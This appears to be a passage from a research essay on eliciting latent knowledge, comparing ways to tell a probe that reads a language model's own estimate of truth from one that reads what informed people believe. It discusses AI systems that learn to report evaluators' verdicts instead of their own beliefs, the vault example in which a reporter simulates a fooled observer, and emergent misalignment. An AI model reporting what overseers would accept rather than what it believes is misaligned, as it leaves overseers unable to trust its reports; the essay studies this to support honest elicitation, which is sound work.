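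$$-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big]$$

When $p_1$ is 0.95, D-BAT's penalty is 2.35 if the second model also outputs 0.95, but only 0.10 if it outputs 0.05. Unlike DivDis, D-BAT rewards the second model for giving the opposite answer wherever the labels allow it.

Both methods did well on datasets built so that two features fit the training labels perfectly. Lee and colleagues trained on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, then tested all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination was 82.4% for the better of two DivDis classifiers and 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. DivDis with four extra labels also beat two other methods that used 128. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, then tested on randomly coloured digits. An ordinary model scored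 12.3%, and the better D-BAT model scored 90.2%.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that these successes depended heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the right rule and the misleading rule disagreed on every unlabelled example, and DivDis when they disagreed on half. At other levels of disagreement, either method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. Moving from the best choice of network and pretraining to the second best could lower accuracy by another 20 points. Training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement.

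High agreement between truth and informed belief is a serious problem for DivDis. If the two features disagree on only one unlabelled question in 200, their mutual information is about 0.95 bits, so DivDis would penalise the correct pair of probes almost as heavily as two identical ones, and would tend to produce some other pair. The researcher could reduce $\lambda_1$, the weight on this penalty, or collect unlabelled questions on which informed people seem likely to be wrong. The second option is probably better, but it requires a good guess about where the errors are. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a way to train disagreeing models without a separate unlabelled set. That helps less here, because unlabelled questions are easy to write but the two features differ on few of them.

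Pagliardini and colleagues also warned that a model can satisfy the objective without learning a new feature if it can easily tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones. For instance, a probe might detect that a question is about advanced mathematics and reverse its answer there. Such a probe would fit every label, but there is little reason to take it seriously. It is like Kukla's universe that follows the known laws only while somebody is watching.

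### How many labels a dispute needs

Once the researcher has two serious rivals, labels on the disputed questions can be very informative. Suppose one probe reads truth, and labelers make independent errors on 10% of the disputed questions. Each label then votes for the truth probe with probability 0.9 and for its rival with probability 0.1. If one probe has received $n$ more votes than the other, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of

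$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{n} = 9^{n}$$

A lead of three votes multiplies the odds by 729, so a researcher who started with odds of 1 to 3 in favour of a probe would end with odds of 243 to 1.

On average, the truth probe's lead grows by $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ per label, because some labels count against it. The researcher therefore needs about $3/0.8$, or nearly four, labels on average to reach a lead of three. If the researcher instead picks questions at random and the probes disagree on one in 200, only one label in 200 helps to choose between them, and the average rises to about 750.

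| Lead in votes | Odds multiply by | Average labels, disputed questions only | Average labels, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 81 | 2.4 | 490 |
| 3 | 729 | 3.7 | 750 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 5.0 | 1,000 |

Lee and colleagues compared the same two strategies. People can label random examples before anyone trains the classifiers, but choosing the examples on which the classifiers disagreed most required far fewer labels. On pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, one label chosen this way was enough.

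The four-label figure assumes that the probes disagree only because they read different features, but real probes also make mistakes. Suppose each probe reads its feature correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, and the features themselves differ on one question in 200. The probes then disagree on about 4.4% of questions, and roughly nine in ten of those disagreements come from these errors. The truth probe is right on only 55% of the disputed questions, so a researcher who labels them at random needs about 430 labels to reach the same confidence. The researcher would do much better to start with disputed questions on which both probes are confident and each gives the same answer when refitted.

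The researcher also needs more labels when there are many rivals, because one is more likely to match by chance. A probe that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of matching four labels, but 20 such probes have a 72% chance of including at least one that does. Ganesh and colleagues warn that selecting among many trained models can overfit in this way. The researcher should confirm the choice of probe on disputed questions that were not used to make it.

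### Where labelling stops working

Labels can rule out many belief probes. A probe for what most people believe might label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and a few labels on questions like that would be strong evidence against it. Better-informed labelers can rule out probes for the beliefs of better-informed people, but they can't rule out a probe for their own informed beliefs, because those match the truth on every question they have checked correctly.

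Every label on a question where those two features disagree is therefore mistaken and favours the belief probe, so the error rate on these questions is 100% rather than 10%. In the earlier example, informed people are wrong about 100 of 10,000 questions. A researcher who labels three of those 100 and assumes a 10% error rate will calculate odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the belief probe, which is the wrong one.

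In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that learn to answer questions from feedback. They proved that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own belief. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce such a system unless something else favours an honest one. The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it leaves open whether evidence from a model's activations could help.

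Even a small chance of a shared misconception limits what labels can establish. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the labelers are systematically mistaken about the disputed questions, so that 90% of their labels favour the wrong probe. A lead of $n$ votes then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.98 \times 9^{n} + 0.02}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 9^{n}}$$

For three votes, the factor is about 46, compared with 729 if the errors were independent. It never exceeds 49, however many labels the researcher adds from the same source.

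Researchers can test for some of these shared errors. They could give two labelers the same questions and then establish the answers by a stronger method, such as a laboratory measurement or a computer-checked proof. If each labeler is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are instead wrong on 6%, then both are right on 86%, and two matching votes on one question multiply the odds by $0.86/0.06$, or about 14, instead of 81. The labelers should work without seeing the probes' answers, and it helps if they use different methods and sources. This test can only reveal mistakes that the stronger method corrects, so it will miss any that the labelers share with the people who run the stronger check.

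### Reporting disputes that nobody can settle

Some disputes will remain, and the researcher can at least report how large they are. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined two measures for this. Take a chosen predictor $h_0$, a set $S$ of competitors that are about as accurate, and $n$ examples. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if someone replaced $h_0$ with a single competitor:

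$$\delta = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one competitor disagrees with $h_0$:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\big]$$

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, and it can be larger because different competitors may disagree with $h_0$ on different examples. In a small dataset of 100 points, Marx and colleagues found four equally accurate linear classifiers. Any two of them disagreed on 50 points, but every point received a conflicting answer from at least one, so the discrepancy was 50% and the ambiguity 100%. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, they found a competitor that was only 1% less accurate than the best model but disagreed with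 it on over 17% of people. The choice among such competitors affected the predictions for 44% of people.

They measured both quantities on the training data, which won't work for probes that tie by fitting every label. Whenever two probes give different yes-or-no answers to a labelled question, one of them must contradict the label. If $h_0$ has error rate $R$ and the competitor's is at most $R + \epsilon$, the two probes can disagree on at most a fraction $2R + \epsilon$ of the labelled questions. For two probes that fit every label, this bound is zero, however much they disagree elsewhere. A researcher should therefore measure ambiguity and discrepancy on the questions the probe is meant for, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers to them.

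Suppose a researcher has a chosen probe, three rivals and 1,000 questions that nobody can check. The rivals disagree with the chosen probe on 30, 40 and 50 questions, with some overlap, so 90 questions are disputed in total. The discrepancy is 5% (50 of 1,000) and the ambiguity is 9% (90 of 1,000). The researcher can use the answers to the 910 undisputed questions and abstain on the other 90. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends both measures to predicted probabilities, points out that the abstention rate then equals the ambiguity.

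The researcher can use the undisputed answers without deciding which probe reads truth, much as van Fraassen's scientist can accept a theory without believing all of it. But abstaining on the disputed questions removes the ones for which a truth probe would be most valuable. Disagreement between the probes can still be useful as an alarm. In the diamond vault, a truth probe and a human-belief probe would disagree when a thief had put a picture in front of the camera, which would be a good reason to send someone to look.

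### Rivals that the search missed

The alarm works only if at least one of the probes reads truth. Suppose a researcher has found three probes, one reading the beliefs of laypeople, one those of engineers and one those of the labelers. If the picture in front of the camera would fool all three groups, all three probes classify the diamond as safe, so the measured ambiguity is zero and the researcher has no reason to abstain.

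Adding a rival can increase the measured ambiguity but never reduce it, so any measurement based on the rivals found so far is a minimum. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that computing these measures exactly requires searching the whole near-optimal set, which is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers use a sample. Marx and colleagues could search the full set for small linear classifiers, using an optimisation method that also gives upper and lower limits on the result if it runs out of time. Linear probes are linear classifiers too, but the search would be much harder for a probe with thousands of weights. Even a complete search would cover only linear probes on the chosen activations, and the truth might be readable only from another layer or only with a nonlinear probe.

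Making the rivals more diverse doesn't guarantee that one of them is right. Benoit and colleagues proved that, for any number $m$ of yes-or-no questions, there are $2m - 1$ sets of answers such that any two sets agree on at most half the questions and no set is right on more than half. For two questions whose true answers are both "yes", the three sets are no–no, no–yes and yes–no. Labelling can't solve this problem, because it only helps a researcher choose among the probes that the search has found. This is a version of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives that a researcher can partly measure.

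How reassuring it is to find no further rival depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the model contains a truth feature that conflicts with all the probes found so far, and that the search would detect such a feature 60% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden conflict falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

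A researcher could estimate the detection rate by planting a known rival, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinions, and counting how often the search finds it. The estimate would probably be too high, because a planted opinion is likely to be more prominent than a truth feature that a model developed on its own.

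## Designing stress tests that separate truth from informed belief

Labels on disputed questions can't distinguish a truth probe from a human-belief probe when the labelers share the beliefs that the human-belief probe reads. A researcher can sometimes avoid this problem by designing questions whose answers the researcher knows but other well-informed people would get wrong. A probe that answers those questions correctly is not reading those people's beliefs.

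### What each kind of stress test requires

D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three kinds of stress test: stratified, shifted and contrastive.

A stratified test divides an ordinary test set into groups and compares a predictor's accuracy across them. Fairness researchers, for example, have compared accuracy across skin types. For a truth probe, one group might be questions that most people answer correctly and the other common misconceptions. Suppose a test has 1,900 questions of the first kind and 100 of the second. A probe that reads popular belief with 98% reliability scores 98% on the first group, 2% on the second and 93.2% overall. The overall score looks respectable, but the gap between the groups shows that the probe is tracking popular belief rather than truth. The comparison requires correct labels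 for questions that people get wrong. Researchers have these labels for popular misconceptions, but not for the mistakes of the best-informed people.

A shifted test measures accuracy on inputs from a different source, such as photographs from a new camera. It also needs correct labels, although a researcher can sometimes reuse old ones. For example, the label stays the same when a photograph of a dog is pixelated or a true statement is translated into Spanish. But if people could check the original statement, informed people also believe its translation, so the truth feature and the human-belief feature agree on both versions.

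In a contrastive test, the researcher changes one input in several ways and compares the probe's answers. Adding "not" to a statement should reverse the answer, and paraphrasing the statement should not change it. The researcher doesn't need to know whether the statement is true, so this test works even on statements that nobody can check.

Unfortunately, informed belief obeys most of the same relations as truth. It passes a negation test as easily as it passes the consistency term of CCS, and rewording a claim doesn't change informed people's minds. Nor does it matter to them who makes the claim, so a test of invariance across speakers can catch a probe that follows Alice's opinion but not one that reads informed belief. To separate the two features, the researcher needs a change that affects one and not the other:

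| Change | Effect on truth | Effect on informed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the statement | Reverses | Reverses |
| Reword the statement | None | None |
| Attribute it to someone else | None | None |
| Give people misleading evidence | None | Reverses |
| Change the fact without telling people | Reverses | None |

### Crossing the facts with the evidence

A two-by-two design can combine the last two changes. For example, a technician could fill 200 vials with a drug and 200 with salt water, then label half of each kind correctly and the other half incorrectly. The doctors would see only the labels and have no reason to distrust them.

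For each vial, the researcher gives a language model a short text that describes the label and reports laboratory measurements from which a careful reader can work out the contents. The text also mentions that the doctors have not seen the measurements. The researcher then runs a probe on the statement "This vial contains the drug." If a truth probe and a belief probe each read their feature correctly 98% of the time, the expected results are:

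| Contents | Label | Vials | "True" answers from a truth probe | "True" answers from a belief probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Drug | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Drug | Salt water | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Salt water | Drug | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Salt water | Salt water | 100 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary test set would contain only the 200 correctly labelled vials. Truth and belief are perfectly aliased on these vials, as in the ally rounds of Jayabahu's game, and both probes get 196 right. On the 200 wrongly labelled vials, the truth probe gets 196 right and the belief probe gets 4. Over all 400, the truth probe is 98% accurate and the belief probe is 50% accurate.

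Real probes may respond to both properties, so it is better to measure two effects than to declare a winner. Let $r_{ab}$ be the share of "true" answers when the contents are $a$ and the label is $b$, with 1 for the drug and 0 for salt water. Then

$$E_{\text{fact}} = \frac{r_{11} + r_{10}}{2} - \frac{r_{01} + r_{00}}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{r_{11} + r_{01}}{2} - \frac{r_{10} + r_{00}}{2}$$

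For the truth probe, the effect of the fact is 0.96 and the effect of the evidence is 0. For the belief probe, the two values are swapped. A probe that gave 90, 60, 40 and 10 "true" answers in the four rows would have a fact effect of 0.5 and an evidence effect of 0.3. It would classify 75% of the vials correctly, and a researcher who saw only that figure might mistake the probe for a noisy truth probe. Each average is taken over 200 vials, so the standard error of either effect is at most 0.05, and an effect much smaller than 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

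If a high density always means the drug, a probe could pass by detecting large numbers, so the measurements should identify the contents in different ways from one vial to the next. The researcher should also check that the model can work out the contents. The belief column is only a prediction until someone shows the labels to doctors and records what they conclude.

Part of the design works even when nobody knows the fact, such as whether a new material will last a century. The researcher could describe a panel of engineers who read a favourable report on the material in one version and an unfavourable report in the other, and tell the model in each version that the report is fabricated. The material is the same in both versions, so the output of a truth probe should stay the same, while the output of a probe for the panel's belief should change. If the model were not told that the reports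 are fabricated, they would be evidence for it too, and its own best estimate could reasonably change.

### Experiments that cross truth with someone's belief

The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answered correctly for Alice and made mistakes for Bob, were an early version of this design. Across 12 datasets, the best method was logistic regression on the activations for pairs of opposite answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. For example, if the AUROC were 0.50 in untruthful contexts and 0.90 in truthful ones, recovering 89% of the gap would raise the lower figure to about 0.86.

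These results were encouraging, but Bob's errors were much simpler than informed human belief. The researchers had also added them by fine-tuning, whereas a model learns what people believe from most of its training text. The datasets are still in use, and *MechELK* (2026) tests a newer method partly on 1,200 questions with quirky models.

Canavan and colleagues put the competing belief in the prompt. They took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a line giving a professor's answer. That answer matched one of the two solutions at random, so it carried no information about which was correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, most of the methods they tried lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

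A 10-point fall in accuracy can mean that a probe follows the professor's opinion quite often. A probe that always followed it would be right half the time, so if a probe was 85% accurate without the professor, a fall to 75% would mean that it followed the professor on about 29% of the problems, assuming that it was as accurate as before on the rest. Changing the punctuation of a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods. Canavan and colleagues suggested that the professor's opinion was more prominent in the activations, which fits what earlier experiments found about CCS.

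They also hoped that combining many probes would help, because a less prominent feature might be the right one even if the most prominent was not. They combined 128 or 256 probes in two ways. The first method counted a probe positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. The second gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

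On the political statements, nearly every method tracked political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of probes built from the directions along which the activations varied most. But combining probes did not reliably solve the problem on other datasets. For online comments, every probing method tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. This is unsurprising for the first way of combining probes, because a vote will favour a prominent belief if most of the probes respond to it. The second way depends on the easy task, which cannot separate truth from informed belief because they agree about the sizes of numbers.

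A two-by-two design can also use beliefs that people have abandoned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and the other five generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 statements of each of several kinds, including these four:

| | The character would accept it | The character would reject it |
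|---|---|---|
| True today | Accepted truths | Rejected truths |
| False today | Accepted falsehoods | Rejected falsehoods |

One accepted falsehood for Darwin was that an ether carries light waves. On Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe gave accepted truths an average score of 0.41, accepted falsehoods −1.10 and rejected falsehoods −0.97. The probe thus scored accepted falsehoods slightly below rejected ones, whereas a probe that tracked the beliefs of the period would have scored them well above. Rejected truths scored 0.24 below accepted truths, which could be due to chance.

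The same study's belief probe, whose direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, separated accepted from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. It can't have done this by detecting truth, since every statement it was trained on was false. But it may have detected how plausible the statements sound rather than whether people believed them, because another language model wrote the accepted falsehoods when asked for superseded theories and the rejected ones when asked for fabrications and already-debunked errors. A difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation, since the two groups covered similar topics.

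Training a model to play a character can also change the truth feature itself. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the study found that fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, and a more intensive method raised them by 0.12. The largest increase, 0.28 for false statements about historical atrocities, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. A probe that passes a test on one model should therefore be retested after further training, because the model's own estimate of what is true may have changed.

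### What the designer believes

The people who designed these experiments knew the correct answers. In the vial test, the technician knows what is in every vial, so a probe that reads the technician's beliefs would give 98, 98, 2 and 2 "true" answers, the same as a truth probe would. The test can rule out a probe for the doctors' beliefs, but it can't distinguish a truth probe from a probe for the beliefs of the person who designed the test. Duhem thought a crucial experiment could never exclude a third possibility like this one.

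Suppose a researcher initially assigns a probability of 30% to the probe tracking truth, 60% to it tracking the doctors' beliefs and 10% to it tracking the technician's beliefs. If the probe's output then matches the contents of the vials, the probability for the doctors' beliefs falls to almost zero, while truth rises to about 75% and the technician's beliefs to about 25%. The odds between truth and the technician's beliefs are still 3 to 1, and testing more vials would not change them.

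The researcher could ask a second technician to swap some of the vials in secret. That would separate truth from the first technician's beliefs, but the second technician would then know the answers. Christiano and colleagues followed this kind of regress through three proposals for the vault, each using better-informed labelers than the last.

In the first proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. The operator, not the observer, then labels the scene. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

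The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It recognises number 9 and matches the operator's label. It can still miss tampering that the predictor failed to notice, but so can the direct translator, so the labels give neither an advantage. The two differ when an AI exploits something no person would think of, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory that depends on unfamiliar physics, because the careful observer checks everything people know about and still finds nothing wrong.

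The second proposal is to expand what people know. AI assistants would help the operator learn new science, and the operator would use it to tamper with the vault in ways that the careful observer could not have recognised. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest and as helpful as their abilities allowed. They still found a counterexample, because training a network to predict something, such as a protein's shape, may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain it. If people don't have the resources to learn everything that the vault's AI knows, a reporter could simulate the best understanding they can reach and match every label they produce.

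The third proposal removes the need for explanation. A search finds whatever change to a person's model of the world would most improve their predictions, and the person adopts it. But the best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. The person could then predict the video perfectly but be unable to tell whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues thought people might eventually recognise how such a model corresponds to familiar objects, but could not describe a procedure that would reliably confirm it. They concluded that better data would not be enough without something in the training that favours the direct translator.

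That conclusion concerns the worst case, because their method rejects a proposal for any conceivable failure, however improbable. Someone choosing a linear probe also cares how probable the rivals are. Each improvement in the labels still leaves a rival, but probably a less plausible one. A language model's training data includes a great deal about what doctors, engineers and ordinary people believe, so the model could easily represent those beliefs. The data includes nothing about what a person would believe after checking 100 software weaknesses or studying for years with AI assistants. The model could compute those beliefs, but it is less likely to do so routinely and store the result where a linear probe can read it.

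### Questions on which people should be undecided

Burns's "don't know" test needs no labels, because it compares only how confident the candidate probes are on questions too hard for any person. The comparison would be useful evidence if a truth probe were confident on those questions and a human-belief probe were not. If a truth probe would be confident on 80% of the questions and a human-belief probe on 20%, one confident answer from a candidate multiplies the odds that it is the truth probe by 4. If the human-belief probe would instead be confident on 70%, one confident answer multiplies those odds by only 1.14.

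There are several reasons to expect the weaker figure. People often have firm opinions about questions they can't answer, and a model that learned from their writing may represent those opinions rather than the doubt they ought to have. When informed people are confidently wrong, as many mathematicians were about Erdős's conjecture, a belief probe that works perfectly should be confident too. A truth probe can also be undecided because the model doesn't know the answer. The test therefore works only on questions whose answers the model knows but people don't, and a researcher who can't check the answers has trouble telling which questions those are.

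Probes may also be confident for no good reason. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between. To measure this, they calculated

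$$C = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions, with average $\mu_G$, and $P$ is the set of scores for the political claims, with average $\mu_P$. $C$ is 1 if every political score equals $\mu_G$, and 0.5 if $G$ and $P$ have the same distribution.

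This experiment used Llama 3.1 70B. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a $C$ of 0.6. Their confidence was about as high on questions with no answer as on questions with one. A value judgement differs from a hard factual question, and the abrupt change of subject may have disrupted some of the methods. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

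A researcher could check for this problem with questions that neither people nor the model could answer, such as whether a coin in a sealed box landed heads. Any probe that often gives probabilities near 0 or 1 on such questions is unsuitable for Burns's test. Using a probe that passes this check would make the test more credible.

### Truth from records and from the future

If the correct answer becomes known only after the probe reads the model, the probe can't have matched it by reading what the designer believed. Abandoned beliefs don't have this advantage. The statement that the ether exists separates truth from what people believed in 1882, but the people who label it today know it is false, and so does every other informed person.

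One variation would be to train a model only on text written before 1882. Today's researchers could then label many of the mistakes that even the best-informed people of that time made. But the model would probably make most of the same mistakes. Its truth feature would then agree with its belief feature on those points, so the labels could not separate the two.

Records can supply answers that human judges don't have. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used a task that involved picking which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answer did not depend on anyone's judgement of the writing. Five human judges were right about 60% of the time on 100 test examples. A model reached about 80% whether it was fine-tuned on labels it had generated itself or on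 correct labels.

These posts would suit a comparison between a truth probe and a belief probe, though nobody used them for one. On 100 pairs, a perfect probe for the judges' beliefs would match the record on 60. If the model's estimate is 80% accurate and its errors are unrelated to the judges', a truth probe would match the record on about 32 of the 40 pairs that the judges got wrong, and the belief probe on none of them. However, the judges lacked information and the bloggers knew the answer, so the test would not rule out that a probe reads the belief of somebody better informed than the judges.

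Forecasts remove that rival, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its estimate. The researcher records what each probe gives for questions about future events and waits for the events to happen. This takes patience, because a forecast usually separates two probes only slightly. Suppose that on one group of questions the first probe gives a probability of 60% and the second gives 40%, and that 60% of the events occur. The average evidence in favour of the first probe is

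$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.117 \text{ bits per question}$$

The researcher needs about 48 such questions for the evidence to favour the first probe's forecasts by a factor of 50. Even then, the result shows only which probe forecasts better. If informed people predict elections better than the model does, the belief probe will forecast better, even if the other probe reads the model's own predictions exactly. Forecasts are useful for this purpose only in subjects where the model predicts better than people do.

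Mathematics is probably the best source of such subjects, because AI systems now answer questions that experts had failed to answer, and a computer can check the proofs. A recent example is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. If each has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. For over fifty years, mathematicians tried to find the smallest exponent that could replace the 3, and many expected it to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint of 24 November 2026 in which OpenAI presents an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. When $n$ is 1,000, $n^2$ is 1 million, $n^{9/4}$ is about 5.6 million and $n^3$ is 1 billion.

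A matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4 came out before the November proof that no method could have a lower exponent. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had already explained the method by 27 October. The proof separates truth from informed belief because it contradicts the exponent of 2 that many experts had expected. The existence of the method does not, since anyone who expected an exponent of 2 also expected that a method with exponent 9/4 was possible.

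As with the Navier–Stokes result, the researcher needs a model that finished training before the answer came out. To be safe, the model should also predate the October method, which may have changed what experts expected.

Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes opinions on whether the exponent is 2 as depending on a sense of how the world should be. This suggests that experts hoped for an exponent of 2 more than they confidently believed in it, so a good belief probe might have given a probability of 70% instead of 99%. The researcher should try to establish how confident experts were from surveys or writing that predate the proof, because people tend to misremember how sure they were.

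An earlier model also may not have had a better estimate. A truth feature tracks the model's own estimate, and a model trained on what experts wrote about the problem may well have estimated an exponent of 2. Even a model that could find the proof might need hours of written reasoning, and its activations on first reading the statement would then not contain the answer. A probe that accepted the old conjecture could therefore still be a truth probe.

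This makes each overturned conjecture weak evidence on its own, but a collection of them could be informative. Suppose that when experts turn out to be wrong, a truth probe has the right answer 30% of the time and a belief probe 5% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of truth by 6, and each wrong answer multiplies them by about 0.74. If a probe is right about three conjectures out of ten, the odds grow by a factor of

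$$6^3 \times \left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^7 \approx 25$$

The collection should include cases where experts were right as well as surprises. News reports tend to cover results that overturn expert opinion, and a probe that reversed every expert belief would get all of those right. To fill the other cells of the two-by-two design, the researcher also needs conjectures that experts correctly expected to be true, conjectures they wrongly doubted, and conjectures they correctly doubted.

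## Breaking ties by simplicity, speed and coherence

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough unless training also favoured the direct translator over the human simulator. They considered five penalties that might do so. Each resembles what philosophers call a theoretical virtue, a merit that scientists look for in a theory besides its fit to the data, such as simplicity or coherence. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory with these virtues is more likely to be true or just easier to use.

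### Are virtuous theories more likely to be true?

In *The Web of Belief* (1970), Quine and Joseph Ullian listed five virtues of a hypothesis: conservatism, modesty, simplicity, generality and refutability. A conservative hypothesis disturbs few existing beliefs, a modest one assumes no more than it needs to, and a refutable one could be shown to be wrong. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* gives Thomas Kuhn's list as accuracy, fruitfulness, consistency, scope and simplicity. Kuhn thought these criteria work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it".

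Ancient astronomy shows how a virtue can decide between theories. Astronomers believed that heavenly bodies move uniformly, but winter in the northern hemisphere is about six days shorter than summer. Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* describes two ways to reconcile this difference with uniform motion. In one, the sun moves at a constant speed round a circle whose centre is some distance from the Earth. In the other, the sun sits on a small circle whose centre travels round a larger circle centred on the Earth.

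Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the displacement of the off-centre circle, and let $R\,\mathbf{u}(t)$ be an arrow of length $R$ that turns at a constant rate. The sun's position as seen from the Earth is

$$\mathbf{e} + R\,\mathbf{u}(t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R\,\mathbf{u}(t) + \mathbf{e}$$

The first model adds the displacement at the start and the second adds it at the end, so they always put the sun in the same place. Ptolemy preferred the off-centre circle because it needs one motion instead of two. Someone else could have preferred the small circle because it keeps the Earth at the centre. Both models were wrong because they had the sun going round the Earth.

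Carrier thinks choices like this reveal what scientists value in a theory, but philosophers disagree about whether those values are a guide to truth. Realists generally think they are. The philosopher Paul Churchland ranked simplicity, coherence and explanatory power alongside fit to the data, and Samuel Schindler argued in 2018 that a theory with all five standard virtues is likely to be true. Van Fraassen held that virtues are good reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it.

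The realist case is strongest for theories that fit the data without special adjustment. A theory that can be adjusted to fit any of ten results equally well assigns each a probability of 10%. A rival that allows only the observed result assigns it a probability of 100%, so the observation favours the rival by a factor of ten. This advantage comes from a difference in likelihoods, but a truth probe and a human-belief probe that fit the same labels have equal likelihoods.

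A simple assumption can also be false and harmful. Sterkenburg recounts how drug trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women then took too high a dose of a sleeping drug. One dose for everyone is simpler than two, but that is not evidence that women's bodies process the drug as men's do.

### When simplicity improves prediction

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, defended a more limited claim, which is that simplicity can improve predictions. They relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A family of curves with many adjustable numbers can fit the random errors in a dataset as well as the underlying pattern, so its fit to old data overstates how well it will predict new data. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, a correction for this is

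$$\text{estimated fit to new data} = \ln L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability of the old data under the best-fitting curve in the family, and $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose a straight line has $\ln L = -40$ and three adjustable numbers, including one for the size of the errors. A ninth-degree polynomial has $\ln L = -36$ and eleven. The polynomial fits the old data better, but its corrected score is $-47$ and the line's is $-43$, so the line should predict better.

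This justifies preferring simple curves, but it doesn't break the tie between the probes. Two linear probes on the same 4,096 activations have the same number of adjustable weights, so they get the same score if they fit the labels equally well. Akaike's formula also estimates accuracy on new data from the same source, where the two probes already agree, while the researcher wants to know which probe will be right on questions that nobody can check.

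Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, questions more generally whether the good performance of such methods on very large samples shows that parsimony is relevant to what we should believe.

### Serious rivals all have virtues

Tulodziecki argued in 2025 that even if virtues did indicate truth, they wouldn't necessarily break most ties, as both sides of the debate usually assume they would. She revised the underdetermination argument so that two incompatible theories are tied if they have the same observable consequences and do equally well on the virtues, and nothing else relevant to belief favours either. A conspiracy theory might lose on the virtues, but scientists rarely need help to reject one, and the theories they seriously argue about all have some virtues.

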